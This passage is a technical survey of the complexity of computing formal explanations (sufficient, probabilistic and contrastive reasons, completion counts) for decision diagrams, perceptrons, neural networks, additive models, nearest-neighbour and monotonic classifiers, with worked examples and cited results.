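For an FBDD, one pass from the leaves to the root computes the share. A leaf's share is its label. A node that tests an open feature gets the average of its two children's shares, and a node that tests a fixed feature gets the share of the child that the feature's value leads to. On the tree for f with the partial input (1,⊥,⊥,⊥), the pass goes as follows:

- The x4 node gets (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2.
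- The x3 node gets (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4.
- The x2 node gets (1/4 + 1)/2 = 5/8.
- The x1 node gets 5/8, because x1 is fixed at 1.

Multiplying by the number of completions, eight, gives the count of 5. Averaging is correct because freeness leaves both values of an open feature equally likely when a node tests it.

### Counting for a perceptron

Checking a sufficient reason for a perceptron is easy because only the worst completion matters, but counting depends on all the completions, many of which may have sums close to the threshold. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is #P-complete for perceptrons by a reduction from counting knapsack solutions. Given a list of integers and a capacity k, the problem is to count the selections from the list that total at most k.

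The reduction uses the integers as weights and k + 1 as the threshold, so the perceptron is positive exactly on the selections that exceed the capacity k. The number of knapsack solutions is therefore 2ⁿ minus the completion count. For example, the integers 3, 2, 1 and 1 with a capacity of 4 give the perceptron for f. It is positive on five of the 16 selections, so the other 11 fit.

Counting knapsack solutions is hard because subtracting the count for capacity k − 1 from the count for capacity k gives the number of selections that total exactly k, and computing that number is #P-complete. In the example, 11 selections fit into a capacity of 4 and 8 fit into a capacity of 3, so 11 − 8 = 3 selections total exactly 4.

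Counting completions is #P-complete for MLPs because formulas can be converted into networks, and the completion count with all features open is the number of instances that make the formula true. Counting is also #P-complete for perceptrons, and the hardness carries over to additive models, which are equivalent to perceptrons when features are binary. Counting is therefore harder for perceptrons than for trees, although finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder for trees.

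### Small weights and approximate counts

Two finer results still separate perceptrons from MLPs. Both start by turning the completion count into a knapsack count without any subtraction. The completion of (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) with the largest sum is (1,1,1,1), whose sum of 7 exceeds the threshold by 2. Changing x2 to 0 lowers the sum by 2, and changing either x3 or x4 to 0 lowers it by 1. A completion is positive exactly when these reductions total at most 2, so the number of positive completions is the number of knapsack solutions for the integers 2, 1 and 1 with capacity 2.

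If the weights are integers, we can count these solutions by recording how many ways there are to reach each total loss, adding one feature at a time:

| Features included | Loss 0 | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Loss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last row gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 completions with a loss of at most 2. The number of columns grows with the value of the weights, as in the method for redundant features. Counting therefore takes polynomial time if the weights are written in unary, where the integer w takes w symbols. For MLPs, counting stays #P-complete even with unary weights, because the conversion from formulas needs only small integer weights.

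For perceptrons, an algorithm can approximate the completion count to within any chosen relative error ε in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Barceló and colleagues obtain this result by applying known approximation algorithms for counting knapsack solutions. For MLPs, such an algorithm could be used to decide satisfiability, because an estimate within 10% of the true count is zero only if the count is zero. No such algorithm exists for MLPs unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomized algorithms could solve every NP problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

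A weaker kind of approximation works for every model that we can evaluate quickly. We draw random completions and record the share that are positive. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, about 26,500 samples give the share to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many features there are. This is consistent with the result for MLPs because such an estimate can't decide satisfiability. If one completion in 2⁵⁰ is positive, the sample will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will be zero, which is within a percentage point of the true share.

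### Why allow exceptions?

A single exception among billions of completions disqualifies a set of features as a sufficient reason, which can make explanations very long. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives the example of a perceptron with 1,000 features and a threshold of 1,250. The first feature has weight 1,000 and the others have weight 1. Every sufficient reason for the all-ones instance contains the first feature and at least 250 others. But if we fix only the first feature, a random completion is positive with a probability above 0.999999, because only 250 of the other 999 features need to be 1.

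A δ-sufficient reason only has to preserve the decision with probability at least δ when the open features are random. With δ = 1, it is an ordinary sufficient reason. In the example, the first feature alone is a 0.999999-sufficient reason, while any exact sufficient reason needs at least 251 features. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller to support the view that explanations with more than nine features are probably too large for people.

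They also describe a bank customer who learns that 95% of applicants with the same few entries would be refused too. If the remaining entries are drawn uniformly at random, however, the 95% is a share of all possible combinations of those entries, most of which may match no actual applicant.

### Fixing more features can lower the probability

For the positive instance (1,1,0,0), different fixed sets preserve the decision with these probabilities:

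| Fixed features | Probability of a positive decision |
|---|---|
| none | 5/16 |
| 1 | 5/8 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |

Fixing feature 3 in addition to feature 1 lowers the probability from 5/8 to 1/2. The instance has x3 = 0, which rules out the positive completions that rely on x3 and x4, so only x2 = 1 can still make the output 1. (This happens for single inputs. If we average over all inputs, fixing more features never lowers the probability, as *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves.)

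The deletion algorithm that finds subset-minimal sufficient reasons can therefore return a set that is not minimal. Suppose δ is 0.6 and we try to remove features 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. Removing feature 1 leaves {2,3,4}, with probability 1/2, so we keep it. Removing feature 2 leaves {1,3,4}, also with probability 1/2, so we keep that too. We can then remove features 3 and 4, and the algorithm returns {1,2}. But {1} alone has probability 5/8, which is enough. The algorithm missed it because it tested removing feature 2 only while features 3 and 4 were still fixed.

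In this case, a second pass over the features removes feature 2. For some other models, repeating the passes doesn't help. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give an example that is equivalent to a classifier with three features that outputs 0 when exactly two of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. For the instance (1,1,1) and δ = 5/8, removing any one feature lowers the probability from 1 to 1/2, so the algorithm keeps all three features. But the empty set also qualifies, because the classifier outputs 1 on five of the eight instances.

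A δ-sufficient reason is *locally minimal* if removing any single feature brings the probability below δ. The full set in the last example is locally minimal but not subset-minimal. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) proves that locally minimal reasons can be found in polynomial time for decision trees and several other model families. Its polynomial-time algorithms for subset-minimal reasons need an NP oracle.

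### Neural networks and the class NP^PP

Finding a smallest δ-sufficient reason for a network is difficult because there are exponentially many candidate sets and checking even one requires a count. The class NP^PP combines these two difficulties, since it contains the problems that an NP procedure can solve with an oracle for PP. PP is the yes/no counterpart of #P, and a typical PP question is whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) notes that researchers assume NP^PP to be significantly harder than either NP or PP.

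A standard NP^PP-complete problem is to decide whether the first k variables of a formula can be set so that the formula is true for more than half of the settings of the remaining variables. For f with k = 1 the answer is yes, because setting x1 = 1 makes f true for five of the eight settings of the other variables. The corresponding Σ2 problem requires the formula to be true for all settings of the remaining variables instead of more than half.

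In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019; journal version 2021), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues prove that, for Boolean formulas and any fixed δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether a decision has a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features is NP^PP-complete. The hardness carries over to MLPs through the usual conversion of formulas to MLPs.

In the standard problem we choose the values of the first k variables, but an explanation can only keep a feature at its value in the instance or leave it random. The reduction by Wäldchen and colleagues therefore gives each of these variables a twin. For f with k = 1, x1 gets a twin v1, and the instance has x1 = 0 and v1 = 1. Keeping x1 stands for choosing x1 = 0, and keeping v1 stands for choosing x1 = 1. When the twins agree, the new formula has the value of f. When they disagree, an extra random feature determines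 whether that value is flipped, so the formula is true with probability 1/2.

If we keep v1 = 1, the twins agree half of the time, and when they do, the formula is true with probability 5/8. The overall probability is (5/8 + 1/2)/2 = 9/16, still a majority. If we keep x1 = 0, the overall probability is (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4. Disagreement between twins pulls the probability toward 1/2 but never past it.

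Further steps change the threshold from 1/2 to δ and replace each remaining variable with the parity of three copies, so that a small set cannot increase its probability by fixing those variables. Fixing one or two copies leaves the parity completely random, and a small set that reaches the required probability can include at most two of these copies.

For δ = 1, the problem is Σ2-complete for MLPs, because a single exception rules out a candidate, so no counting is needed. By Toda's theorem, NP^PP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. Allowing exceptions can make the shortest explanation much shorter, but it therefore makes that explanation harder to find, unless the hierarchy collapses.

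Wäldchen and colleagues note that much of this hardness comes from probabilities extremely close to δ, which few users would care about. They define a version with a gap, in which the answer must be "yes" if some set of k features reaches δ and "no" if none reaches even δ − γ. In between, either answer is acceptable. Sampling can then replace the PP oracle. Choosing the set remains hard because their inapproximability result for circuits, mentioned earlier, holds even with the gap. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest size within a factor of n^(1−α) for any α > 0.

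### Decision trees

For trees, the counting pass gives the exact probability for any proposed set, so the only difficulty is choosing the set. Arenas and colleagues show that for every fixed δ between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest δ-sufficient reason for a tree unless P = NP.

Their hardness theorem for subset-minimal reasons applies when δ is part of the input. The proof first shows that, for trees, it is NP-hard to decide whether one or more of a given set of fixed features can be released without lowering the probability of a positive decision. It then shows that an algorithm for subset-minimal reasons would solve this problem. Testing the features one at a time is not enough, because releasing several together can raise the probability even when releasing any one of them alone lowers it, as in the three-feature example.

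The problem is tractable for two kinds of decision tree. In the first, a constant bounds the number of features that occur both inside and outside any given subtree. Finding a smallest or a subset-minimal reason then takes polynomial time. The second kind is monotone trees, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a positive decision negative. For these, finding a subset-minimal reason takes polynomial time.

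For a monotone model and a positive instance, no smaller subset of a locally minimal set S can reach δ. Fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the probability, and fixing one at 0 never raises it. S therefore can't contain a feature fixed at 0, because we could remove that feature without lowering the probability. Now suppose a smaller subset of S reaches δ. We can add back the missing features, all fixed at 1, until only one is left out, and the probability never falls below δ. But then we could have removed that last feature from S, which contradicts local minimality.

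Subercaseaux and colleagues use the same argument for perceptrons, where the sign of a feature's score determines whether fixing that feature helps. If the features are independent, every locally minimal δ-sufficient reason of a perceptron is therefore subset-minimal.

### Perceptrons and a slightly different δ

Perceptrons have the opposite difficulty from trees. The exact probability is hard to compute, but the best set of a given size is easy to choose. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, with uniformly random features, the k features with the highest scores preserve the decision with at least as high a probability as any other k features. These are the same scores that give the smallest exact reason. For the instance (1,0,1,1), the scores are 3, −2, 1 and 1, so we fix features 1, 3 and 4 in that order:

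| Number of fixed features | Set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5/16 |
| 1 | {1} | 5/8 |
| 2 | {1,3} | 3/4 |
| 3 | {1,3,4} | 1 |

To find a smallest δ-sufficient reason, we only need the first row that reaches δ. Even so, no polynomial-time algorithm can always do this exactly unless a perceptron's positive instances can also be counted in polynomial time. If δ is m/2ⁿ, the empty set qualifies for a positive instance exactly when the perceptron has at least m positive instances, so we could use an exact algorithm to count them by varying m.

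Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore relax the problem. Given δ and a tolerance ε, the algorithm may return a smallest δ\*-sufficient reason for any δ\* between δ − ε and δ + ε. It works in three steps:

1. Choose δ\* at random from this interval.
2. Sort the features by score.
3. Use binary search to find the smallest number of top features that reaches δ\*, estimating each probability by sampling.

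Sampling gives the wrong answer only if the true probability is very close to δ\*. Binary search compares only about log n probabilities with δ\*, and a randomly chosen δ\* is unlikely to be close to any of them. The algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − γ and takes time roughly proportional to n/(ε²γ²). A bank that must not overstate its guarantee can shift the interval up to start at δ. A user who mainly wants a short explanation can shift it down to end at δ, which keeps the result no larger than the smallest δ-sufficient reason.

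The guarantee applies only to the probability, so the number of features can vary a lot within the interval. For (1,0,1,1) with δ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm may return one, two or three features, depending on which δ\* it draws. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that raising the required probability by any fixed amount can increase the size of the smallest reason by a factor of nearly √n.

The running time is also less favorable than it looks. They acknowledge that 500 features with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 already require a lot of computation, and the formula in their algorithm gives more than 100 million samples per estimate. The method relies on every feature being 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a feature with a high score almost always has its current value, fixing it gains little, and the greedy order may be wrong. It was still an open question when they wrote whether an efficient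 algorithm exists for such distributions.

For trees, Kozachinskiy's theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve even the relaxed problem unless satisfiability has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm. Sampling removes the difficulty of counting, which is the only obstacle for perceptrons, but it doesn't help choose the set of features.

### Explanations with weights

In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) say that, as far as they know, the result for linear models is the main positive one to date. Their own explanations are lists of weights, at most k of them nonzero, rather than sets of features. Features take the values −1 and +1, and the weighted sum at the instance must equal the model's output there.

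This also works for models that predict a number. In their example, a model assigns an applicant an interest rate of 8%. The explanation attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history. A set of features would include the same two but wouldn't show that the first lowers the rate and the second raises it.

Such an explanation covers every input that has the same weighted sum as the instance. This includes all inputs that agree with the instance on the chosen features, and possibly others. For example, if one feature contributes +2 and another −2, changing both leaves the sum unchanged. For a yes/no classifier, the "relevance error" is the probability that a random covered input gets a different label from the instance. Koriche and colleagues prove that minimizing this error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so using weights instead of sets does not avoid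 the hardness that Wäldchen and colleagues found.

They instead minimize the "fidelity error", which measures how far the weighted sum is from the model's output on random inputs near the instance. A parameter σ controls how near these inputs are, with σ = 0 giving the uniform distribution. The relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times the fidelity error. This is because all k chosen features keep their values with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ, so at least this share of the random inputs is covered. On covered inputs, the weighted sum equals the model's output at the instance, so the two errors measure the same difference. A large relevance error therefore implies a large fidelity error.

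With k = 5 and σ = 0, the factor is 32, so the bound is informative only if the fidelity error is below about 3%. With σ = 3, the factor is only about 1.3, but each feature of a random input changes with probability 5%, so the guarantee is strongest for inputs that hardly differ from the instance.

Minimizing the fidelity error on a sample is still NP-hard. In the experiments, however, an exact optimization solver found provably best weights within seconds on small and medium-sized datasets, though not on the largest. The relevance error of a faster polynomial-time method rarely differed from the solver's by more than a few hundredths. Both had a consistently lower relevance error than LIME, a widely used tool that fits a simple linear model around the input. LIME sometimes matched the model better on random inputs, but only because its weighted sum did not have to reproduce the model's output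 at the instance.

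## Rule lists, additive models, nearest neighbours and other families

Besides decision diagrams, perceptrons and MLPs, people train classifiers that are lists of rules, votes among many trees, sums of one curve per feature, or stored examples that a program compares with each new input. Audemard and colleagues studied nine queries on seven families: decision trees, DNF formulas, decision lists, random forests (a majority vote of trees), boosted trees (a weighted vote), Boolean MLPs (whose units all output 0 or 1) and binarized neural networks (whose weights are mostly −1 or 1). All nine queries are tractable for decision trees, but none is tractable for any of the other six families unless P = NP.

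| Query | Answer for f |
|---|---|
| Find one minimal sufficient reason | {1,2} for (1,1,1,1) |
| List the nearest counterfactuals | (0,1,1,1) for (1,1,1,1) |
| List the minimum-cardinality explanations | (1,1,0,0) for (1,1,1,1) |
| Count the instances with a given label | 11 negative |
| List the instances with a given label | five positive ones |
| Is a feature value mandatory for a label? | x1 = 1 is, for positive |
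| Is a feature irrelevant to a label? | none of the four is |
| Can raising a feature lose a positive label? | never |
| How far is an instance from the remotest one with its label? | 2 for (1,1,1,1) |

A minimum-cardinality explanation of an instance is what we get by changing as many of its ones to zeros as possible while keeping the same label. It doesn't guarantee the label of any other input, so finding one can be easy for trees even though finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard. For x1 OR NOT x2 at (1,1), the minimum-cardinality explanation is (0,0), which has no ones, but the empty set is not a sufficient reason because (0,1) is negative.

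### From one formula to six families

Audemard and colleagues prove hardness for nine queries across six families without writing 54 separate proofs. They reduce satisfiability to each query for a classifier in CNF, then translate CNF formulas into the other families.

Their reduction for finding one minimal sufficient reason starts from a CNF formula α over x1, …, xₙ₋₁. It adds a variable xₙ and a clause that excludes the all-ones instance:

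ρ = α AND (NOT x1 OR … OR NOT xₙ).

The instance to explain is all ones, which ρ makes negative whatever α is. There are two cases:

- If α is unsatisfiable, ρ is always 0. The empty set then guarantees the decision, so it is the only minimal reason.
- If α is satisfiable, we take an assignment that makes it true and set xₙ to 0. This satisfies the extra clause as well, so ρ has a positive instance and the empty set is not a sufficient reason.

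Any algorithm that returns a minimal reason can therefore be used to decide whether α is satisfiable, because the reason is empty exactly when α is unsatisfiable. The extra variable is needed for formulas such as x1 AND x2, where it is x3, because only the all-ones assignment satisfies them. Without x3, the added clause would exclude that assignment and make ρ unsatisfiable. With x3, the instance (1,1,0) is positive, and the minimal reason for (1,1,1) is {3}. The same ρ and instance also show that finding a counterfactual is hard, because one exists exactly when α is satisfiable.

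The translations are short. One CNF for f is x1 AND (x2 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x4), and it becomes this decision list:

1. If x1 = 0, output 0.
2. If x2 = 0 and x3 = 0, output 0.
3. If x2 = 0 and x4 = 0, output 0.
4. Otherwise, output 1.

For a random forest, we turn each of the n clauses into a small tree and add n − 1 trees that always vote 0. With three clauses, the forest has five trees and a majority needs three votes, so the forest outputs 1 only if all three clause trees vote 1. Giving the trees equal weights turns the forest into a boosted ensemble. A Boolean MLP needs one hidden unit per clause and an output unit that outputs 1 only if every hidden unit is 1.

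In a binarized network no weight can be 0, so every unit has a nonzero weight on every feature, including those absent from its clause. The translation therefore feeds in every feature twice and gives the two copies of an absent feature opposite weights, which cancel. The network matches the formula only on inputs whose copies agree, so this translation is less exact than the others.

A CNF formula cannot be converted into a DNF this way, but its negation is a DNF of the same size. Since the queries cover both labels, explaining a negative decision of the CNF is the same task as explaining a positive decision of its negation.

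### Why a readable list can be hard to query

Anyone can apply a decision list by hand, but the rule that fires can contain too few conditions to explain the output. On (1,0,1,1), the hollyhock list described earlier reaches its third rule, "if x3 and x4 are both 1, output 1". Those two features don't guarantee the label, because the second rule would output 0 if x1 were 0. Adding x1 gives the sufficient reason, {1,3,4}.

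The rule can also contain too many conditions:

1. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, output 0.
2. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, output 0.
3. Otherwise, output 1.

On (1,1), the first rule fires with two conditions, but x1 = 1 alone guarantees the output 0, because the second rule also outputs 0 when x2 = 0. This is easy to see with two rules, but with hundreds we have to check whether the rules that output 0 together cover every assignment of the remaining features, which is a satisfiability problem.

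Audemard and colleagues point out that all their families can represent every Boolean function, whereas people usually train models from narrower classes, such as lists whose rules have a bounded number of conditions. Finding a minimal reason remains hard even with at most three conditions per rule, because satisfiability is NP-complete for formulas with at most three literals per clause, and any such formula can be written as such a list. If the formula is true on the all-ones instance, it is satisfiable. Otherwise, the list classifies that instance as negative, and its minimal reason is empty exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

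Solver performance differs greatly across the six families, even though they look equally hard in this comparison. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* reports that existing methods find one minimal reason efficiently in practice for decision lists, random forests and other tree ensembles. Marques-Silva attributes this to good encodings, since decision lists and majority-vote forests translate into ordinary satisfiability problems, for which solvers are highly optimized. Medium-sized and large neural networks were still a challenge when he wrote in 2024.

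### Additive models

A generalized additive model computes a separate score for each feature and adds the scores up:

f(x) = step(β₀ + β₁f₁(x1) + … + βₙfₙ(xn)).

Each component fᵢ can be any function of its feature, and plotting it shows how the score depends on that feature, which is why many people consider additive models interpretable. Additive models on binary features are perceptrons, so new questions arise only when features have more than two values.

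*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) compares additive models built from three kinds of component: splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, usually cubic; small ReLU networks, one for each feature, as in neural additive models; and boosted trees, as in explainable boosting machines. The features can take values from a small fixed set, a large range of integers written in binary, or the real numbers.

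| Feature values | Components | Checking or finding a smallest sufficient reason | Smallest contrastive reason | Completion count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixed set | any | P | P | #P-complete |
| Large integer range or real | splines | P | P | #P-complete |
| Large integer range or real | neural or boosted | coNP-hard | NP-complete | #P-complete |

Small sets make the queries easy because we can try every value. Suppose a lender adds up these scores and grants a loan if the total is at least 0:

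| Feature | Possible scores | Applicant's score | Applicant's score minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −2, 0, 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Debt | −3, 1, 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Years in job | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The applicant's total is 4, so the lender grants the loan. If no feature is fixed, the worst total is −6. Fixing a feature raises this worst total by the number in the last column, whatever else is fixed, so sorting the features by that number works as it does for a perceptron. Fixing income and debt raises the worst total to 3, and no single feature raises it to 0, so these two features form the smallest sufficient reason. The same column shows that income alone is the smallest contrastive reason, because changing it can lower the applicant's total by 5, from 4 to −1, and reverse the decision.

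This method needs the lowest value of each component (or the highest, for a negative decision). Each cubic piece of a spline reaches its lowest value at an end or at one of at most two points where its slope is zero, so there are few points to check, even over the real numbers. The graph of a neural component consists of straight pieces, and a deep network can have exponentially many, so the list of candidates is no longer short. For example, two ReLU units can compute 2x − 4·max(0, x − 1/2), which folds the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself. Repeating the fold m times gives 2ᵐ pieces. Finding the lowest value over a large integer range is NP-hard, which can be shown with the same digit-extracting network that made necessity hard for numerical features.

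If every node in a boosted component's trees compares the same feature with a threshold, the thresholds divide that feature's range into intervals on which the component is constant. There are at most as many thresholds as nodes, so trying one value per interval finds the component's lowest score in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, the hardness that Bassan and colleagues report for boosted components can therefore arise only with more complex tests, such as tests on individual binary digits, or with components that take many features at once.

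Even where additive networks are hard to explain, they are easier to explain than unrestricted ones. Binary search with an NP oracle finds each component's lowest value, and sorting then gives a smallest sufficient reason. An NP oracle is probably not enough for an unrestricted MLP, where the problem is Σ2-complete.

Counting completions is #P-complete in every row because perceptrons are a special case. When each feature has a small set of possible values and the weights are small integers, tabulating all possible totals still works. The difficulty comes from the step function, as Bassan and colleagues show with Shapley values, which measure a feature's average effect on the expected output as features become fixed one by one. When an additive model predicts a number and its features are independent, the Shapley value of feature i is βᵢ times the difference between fᵢ(xᵢ) and its average,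 which takes polynomial time to compute for small sets of values. When the same model outputs a label, the output is no longer a sum of separate feature terms, and computing Shapley values becomes #P-complete.

### Nearest neighbours

Bassan and colleagues find this dependence on the input domain surprising because they don't see it in trees, tree ensembles or neural networks. It also occurs in nearest-neighbour classifiers. A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new input the majority label of its k closest examples. Showing those examples can justify a decision, but Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that this doesn't help much when each example has hundreds of features and nobody knows which ones matter.

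The analysis of k-nearest-neighbour classifiers considers odd k and resolves ties with the positive label. For real-valued features, it focuses on straight-line distance (ℓ2) and the sum of the absolute differences in each feature (ℓ1). For binary features, it uses the number of features that differ.

| Features and distance | k | Checking a sufficient reason | Smallest sufficient reason | Nearest counterfactual |
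|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, ℓ2 | any fixed k | P | NP-complete | P |
| Real, ℓ1 | 1 | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Real, ℓ1 | 3 or more | coNP-complete | NP-hard | NP-complete |
| Binary | 1 | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Binary | 3 or more | coNP-complete | Σ2-complete | NP-complete |

With real-valued features, the nearest counterfactual minimizes the total distance moved, which is not the same as changing the fewest features.

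The ℓ2 distance is easy to work with because the points equally far from two examples form a straight line or, in more dimensions, a flat hyperplane. Suppose the only examples are (0,0), which is negative, and (4,2), which is positive. An input y is at least as close to (4,2) when

(y1 − 4)² + (y2 − 2)² ≤ y1² + y2².

The squares cancel and leave 2y1 + y2 ≥ 5, so this classifier is a perceptron on real inputs. With more examples, each label's region is a union of pieces with flat sides. To check a sufficient reason, we use linear programming to test whether any piece with the opposite label contains a completion. Finding the nearest point of a piece is a convex quadratic program, which can also be solved in polynomial time.

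The algorithm goes through the possible sets of neighbours, so the number of pieces grows exponentially with k. For counterfactuals this is probably unavoidable. When k is part of the input, the problem is NP-complete, and Barceló and colleagues give evidence from parameterized complexity that no algorithm can limit k's effect on running time to a factor independent of the dataset's size.

Under the ℓ1 distance, finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-complete even for k = 1 with one positive and one negative example. The proof encodes a knapsack problem. For example, the input (0, 0, 0) is at distance 9 from the negative example (1.8, 2.7, 4.5) and distance 10 from the positive example (2, 3, 5), so it is classified as negative. Raising a feature from 0 to the negative example's value gains nothing, because the input moves equally closer to both examples. Raising it further, up to the positive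 example's value, moves the input closer to the positive example and away from the negative one. Raising it beyond that value again gains nothing.

Each feature is therefore like an item in a knapsack problem, with the distance moved as its weight and the gap between the examples as its value. With a total movement of 5, we can move either the third feature to 5 or the first two to 2 and 3. Either way, both examples are then at distance 5, and the tie gives the positive label. A total movement of 4 is not enough. With many features, finding the best ones to move is as hard as the knapsack problem.

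Checking a sufficient reason is still easy for k = 1 under the ℓ1 distance, and also for binary features. If some completion is closest to an example with the opposite label, then so is the completion that copies that example's values into all the open features, because copying reduces the distance to that example by at least as much as the distance to any other. Testing one completion per stored example is therefore enough.

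With k = 3, a completion must be close to two examples with the opposite label to change the prediction, and moving towards one may move it away from the other. The copying trick therefore fails, and checking becomes coNP-complete. Finding even one minimal reason also becomes intractable.

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard even for k = 1, by another reduction from vertex cover. For the graph with edges a–b, b–c, c–d and b–d, the classifier stores one negative and two positive examples per edge. The negative example has ones only at the edge's two ends, and each positive example changes one of those ones to 0. The all-zeros input is then positive. Fixing only b at 0 is not sufficient, because the completion (0,0,1,1) is the negative example for c–d. Fixing both b and c at 0 is sufficient, because every negative example has a 1 at b or c, and the positive example without that 1 is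 always closer to the completed input. In general, the sufficient reasons for the all-zeros input are exactly the vertex covers.

In experiments with k = 1, solvers answered even the NP-hard queries in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. The nearest counterfactual for one handwritten 4 differed from it in 13 of 784 black-and-white pixels and was classified as a 9.

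### Monotonic classifiers

In *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021) give an algorithm for classifiers in which raising a feature never lowers the predicted class. It finds a minimal sufficient reason with only two runs of the classifier per feature, and it needs no other information about how the classifier works.

To check a set of features, the algorithm builds two completions, one with every open feature at its lowest possible value and one with every open feature at its highest. Every other completion lies between these two, so by monotonicity its class lies between theirs. If these two completions receive the same class, every completion does.

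Their example is a grading rule with marks from 0 to 10. The final score is the larger of 0.3·quiz + 0.6·exam + 0.1·homework and the mark for an optional project. A score of 9 earns an A. A student with marks of 10, 10, 5 and 0 scores 9.5. The algorithm tries to free one feature at a time:

| Feature to free | Lowest completion | Highest completion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 6.5, a C | A | keep |
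| Exam | 3.5, an E | A | keep |
| Homework | 9, an A | A | drop |
| Project | 9, an A | A | drop |

The quiz and exam marks therefore guarantee the A. To find a minimal contrastive reason, the algorithm starts with all features open and fixes one at a time, as long as the two extremes still receive different classes. If it takes the features in the order of the table, only the exam stays open.

The method works for numerical features and for any monotonic model, including a monotonic neural network. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard, because the vertex-cover formula is monotonic and the smallest sufficient reasons for its all-ones instance are the smallest vertex covers. Listing the minimal reasons is harder than for perceptrons. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a decision by a classifier with N features has more than N/2 minimal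 reasons, so an algorithm that lists them with polynomial delay is unlikely. Their own listing algorithm calls a satisfiability solver once per explanation.

They compared their algorithm with Anchor, a tool that looks for sufficient conditions by sampling. On a bankruptcy dataset, Anchor ran the classifier 1,217 times, while their algorithm ran it 24 times. Anchor's explanations had counterexamples for 64% of the instances in that dataset and 19% in a second one.

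### d-DNNF circuits

d-DNNFs are more general than the Decision-DNNFs that Darwiche and Hirth used. The inputs of an AND gate still share no variables, but an OR gate no longer has to test a variable, as long as at most one of its inputs is true on any instance. *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (2021) proves that one can find a minimal sufficient reason and a minimal contrastive reason for a d-DNNF in polynomial time.

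The two conditions make it easy to count positive completions, which is enough to check a sufficient reason. At an AND gate, we multiply the counts of the inputs because they concern different features. At an OR gate, we first double each input's count for every open feature that the input doesn't mention, then add the counts because no instance makes two inputs true. A set of features guarantees a positive decision when all its completions are positive, and a negative decision when none is. The deletion algorithm can then find a minimal reason for either label without a separate circuit for the negated classifier.

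A d-DNNF for f is x1 AND (x2 OR (NOT x2 AND x3 AND x4)). If we fix features 1 and 3 at 1, the part with x2 contributes two positive completions and the part with NOT x2 contributes one. Only three of the four completions are positive, so the set {1,3} is not sufficient. In the simpler formula x2 OR (x3 AND x4), both inputs to the OR can be true at once. Adding their counts would give 4 + 2 = 6 positive settings of the three features instead of 5, because the setting with all three at 1 would be counted twice.

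The hardness results for FBDDs also hold for d-DNNFs, for finding a smallest sufficient reason and for testing redundancy. The 2021 method lists several minimal reasons of either kind with one call to an NP oracle per reason. In its experiments, these calls took negligible time when the number of reasons was small.

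## What makes a model hard to explain: depth, number of ensemble members, explanation size

Ordinary complexity theory measures difficulty against the total size of the input, so very different models often fall in the same complexity class. For example, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is NP-complete for networks whether they have one hidden layer or fifty. Parameterized complexity measures difficulty more finely by treating one quantity, the parameter, separately from the rest of the input. For explanation queries, the parameter can be the number of features in the explanation, the number of models in an ensemble or the number of leaves in a tree.

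### Vertex cover and clique

Barceló and colleagues introduce the idea with two NP-complete graph problems, vertex cover and clique. They also use vertex cover in their hardness proof for networks. Clique is the problem of deciding whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to each other.

To find a vertex cover of at most k vertices, we pick any edge that isn't covered yet. One of its two ends must be in the cover, so we try both and repeat with one fewer vertex allowed. This gives at most 2ᵏ branches, each taking time proportional to the size of the graph. With k = 10 there are at most 1,024 branches, whether the graph has a hundred vertices or a million. Nobody knows a comparable method for clique. Trying every set of ten vertices in a graph with 1,000 vertices means checking about 2.6 × 10²³ sets, and in all known algorithms the exponent of the graph's size grows with k.

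Vertex cover is *fixed-parameter tractable* (FPT), meaning an algorithm solves it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where f is a computable function and the exponent c doesn't depend on k. A problem is in XP if an algorithm solves it in time n^f(k), which is polynomial for each fixed k, though the exponent may grow with k. Some problems stay NP-hard even when the parameter is a constant. For example, graph colouring, with the number of colours as the parameter, is NP-hard for three colours.

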